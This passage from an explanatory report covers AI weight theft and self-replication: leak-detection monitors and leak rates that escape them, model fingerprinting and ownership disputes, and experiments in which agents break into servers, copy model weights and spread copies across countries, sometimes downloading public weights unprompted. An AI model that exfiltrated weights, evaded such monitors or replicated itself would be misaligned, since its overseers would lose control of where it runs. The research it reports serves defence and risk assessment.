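1 TB / (1 TB per day × 0.005) = 200 days

instead of one. By then, the developer may have found the intruder or replaced the model with a better one.

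This estimate assumes that the intruder has no other way to get the weights out, such as stealing a disk, uploading them from a developer's laptop or signalling through the timing of answers. It also assumes that the intruder cannot change the log, tamper with the verification server or predict which answers the server will check. Rinberg and colleagues stress that the system detects suspicious answers but does not prevent theft by itself.

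Even a low false-alarm rate per token leads to false alarms over a long period. For example, 250 answers of 280 tokens each contain 70,000 tokens, so a rate of 0.01% per token produces about seven false alarms. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested the 2025 rule by raising an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous. The alarm went off in at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers. The 2025 paper had left open how to combine evidence over time, so this tested only one way to use its rule.

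Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues instead keep a running score that starts at 1. After each answer, they multiply it by

1 + λ(*A* − *q*)

where *A* is 1 if the answer contains a suspicious mismatch and 0 otherwise, *q* is a cautious estimate of how often honest answers contain one, and λ controls how strongly the score reacts. With *q* = 0.1 and λ = 2, a suspicious answer multiplies the score by 2.8 and any other answer multiplies it by 0.8. If one honest answer in ten looks suspicious, the average factor is exactly 1, so honest traffic has no tendency to raise the score. The full method averages several such scores and raises an alarm at 200. The chance that an honest server ever sets it off is at most 1%, however long the monitoring lasts, provided that the questions and software stay similar to those used for calibration.

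In every simulated stream on all four models tested, the method caught an intruder who didn't know the seed, typically after 6 to 14 answers, and it raised no false alarms. An intruder who knew the seed was harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the method detected every leak of 0.026 bits per token within 250 answers, but on Qwen3-30B-A3B it detected no leaks of 0.030 bits per token. Stealing a large model through such slow leaks could be impractical, but Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues warn that small secrets could still get out. A private key can be as short as 256 bits, so the purchasing agent's key should not be on the server that runs the model.

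### Recognising a stolen model

If the weights are stolen, their owner may later find a suspicious model and want to show that it was derived from them. Even a little extra training changes the hash of the weights, so the owner needs a fingerprint that survives such changes.

In July 2025, an anonymous group compared Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE with Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by measuring how widely the weights vary in each layer, a pattern that survives further training. The two models' patterns had a correlation of 0.927, compared with roughly 0.3 to 0.7 for unrelated models. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) reports that Huawei denied deriving its model from Qwen and that no neutral party could repeat the analysis.

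Bin Adil and Aamir built a public tool for such disputes. It samples 100 to 300 megabytes from a model and compares the sample with known base models. In a test on 15 real models, it found the right parent for all 13 descendants and made no false match in 107 other comparisons. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst possible error, so the tool reports only that a model's weights are "statistically consistent with derivation" from another's.

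Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, look at the model's calculations instead of its weights. As a model reads a text, each layer *l* changes a long list of numbers, *h*. They measure the size of the change relative to the list:

ρ = ‖*h*ₗ₊₁ − *h*ₗ‖ / ‖*h*ₗ‖

This value and two related ones, measured at every layer for 200 texts, form the fingerprint. A thief can reorder the numbers inside a model without changing its answers, but the fingerprint stays the same because the size of a list doesn't depend on its order.

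Among 56 models from seven families, the method correctly classified all 98 related pairs and all 672 unrelated ones. It also recognised six models that other developers had made by training Llama-2-7B further. Two older methods that compare weights made no false matches but missed 6% and 8% of related pairs. Three others that compare the lists of numbers directly found every related pair but also matched 71% to 100% of unrelated ones, partly because separately trained models come to represent text in similar ways. Tang and colleagues used the same threshold for every method, so some of the older ones might do better with a different threshold.

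These tests need access to the suspicious model's weights or internal calculations, which a thief who sells only its answers won't provide. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Ownership*, therefore plant a mark before release. They train the model to build its conclusions in one subject, such as medicine, according to secret patterns of meaning, while the wording can vary. The owner later asks 100 ordinary medical questions and counts the conclusions that fit. In unmarked models, at most about 3% of conclusions fit by chance. To keep the risk of a false accusation below one in a thousand, the owner needs a threshold of

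100 × 0.0295 + √(100/2 × ln 1000) ≈ 21.5

which Sun and colleagues round up to 22.

Tests detected the mark in all 57 combinations of marked model and conditions, including after compression and further training, with no false positives. The mark also passed to a model trained on the marked model's answers, even when only 5% of those answers came from the marked subject, so it can reveal some distillation, which modelDNA can't detect. The tests used small models, with 3 to 7 billion parameters.

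Showing that one model was built from another does not show that the copy is unauthorised. In March 2026, the coding company Cursor launched a model called Composer 2 without naming the model underneath. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model* (2026) reports that employees of Moonshot, a Chinese developer, examined Composer 2 and found that it was built on their Kimi K2.5. Moonshot then confirmed that Cursor was using Kimi under "an authorized commercial partnership" through the hosting company Fireworks AI, in a statement reproduced by Willison (2026). Cursor's co-founder Aman Sanger called the failure to name Kimi "a miss" (eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech*). An owner who finds a model built on its own therefore has to check its existing licences, including any granted through intermediaries, before alleging theft.

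### Can agents copy themselves?

An AI agent might also make an unauthorised copy of itself. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent installing a complete, working copy of itself, including its weights and software, on other machines without human supervision.

In 2025, the UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench separately tested the skills an AI system needs to replicate itself: obtaining resources, getting its weights out, installing them elsewhere and staying in operation. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, given ten attempts at each task, had a success rate above 50% in 15 of the 20 groups of tasks.

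Air and colleagues instructed agents to break into a server with a deliberate security flaw, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy. An attempt counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

| Agent's model | Attempts, excluding refusals | Working copies |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 36 | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 47 | 0% |
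| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 33% |

GPT-5.4 refused in another 46 runs and Qwen3.5-122B-A10B in 77. Only the Qwen agents copied themselves, because the Claude and GPT agents had no access to their own weights and copied Qwen's instead. In one run, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a server in Canada to others in the US, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with each copy breaking into the next server without human help.

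The servers each had one easily exploited flaw and none of the defences a company would normally have. The agents also knew where to find the servers. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory is probably finding vulnerable machines with enough GPU memory to run the model. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) describes a similar experiment on an isolated network, in which an AI-driven worm spread using a model that runs on a single GPU. Individual break-ins often failed, but the copies kept trying until some succeeded.

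Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, rated the evidence for autonomous replication "Speculative" because the two studies they assessed had conflicting results. Their review covers models available up to mid-2025, so it does not include the later rise from 6% to 81%. Their warning that artificial tests may not predict behaviour in real use also applies to the newer experiments.

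The evidence is mixed on whether agents would copy themselves without instructions. Air and colleagues cite *Dive into the Agent Matrix* (2025), in which over half of the models tested tried to replicate when they were under pressure and had access to a cluster of machines. Air and colleagues also report that the UK AI Security Institute saw no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

Copying a large model leaves traces. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B takes up about 119 gigabytes, and each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make. Transfers of this size are routine at an AI company, but a furniture maker has little reason to send out that much data, so an alarm on unusual traffic could be useful there.

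### When anyone can download the weights

In some of Air and colleagues' successful runs, the agent downloaded Qwen's weights from Hugging Face, a public website for sharing models, instead of copying them from its own machine, without anyone suggesting it. An agent based on a published model can therefore copy itself without getting any weights past its owner's defences, although it still has to transfer its instructions and software.

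Encryption and leak detection can't keep published weights secret, and the developer can't recall them. Copying them is usually allowed, so a fingerprint is mainly useful for showing that someone has broken a licence. Air and colleagues note that anyone who has the weights can also remove the model's safety training by training it further. Published models are getting better, and researchers quoted in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* say these models are helping China catch up with the US in AI.

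There is also no reliable record of where published models end up. Hugging Face hosted about 2.9 million model repositories in July 2026, and Bin Adil and Aamir cite a finding that over 60% of its models have no listed parent model. Copies on private machines don't appear on the site.

If the furniture maker switched its purchasing agent to a published model, a thief would need to steal only the agent's instructions, memory and keys, as with a rented model. These might take up a few megabytes, too little to trigger an alarm on unusual traffic.
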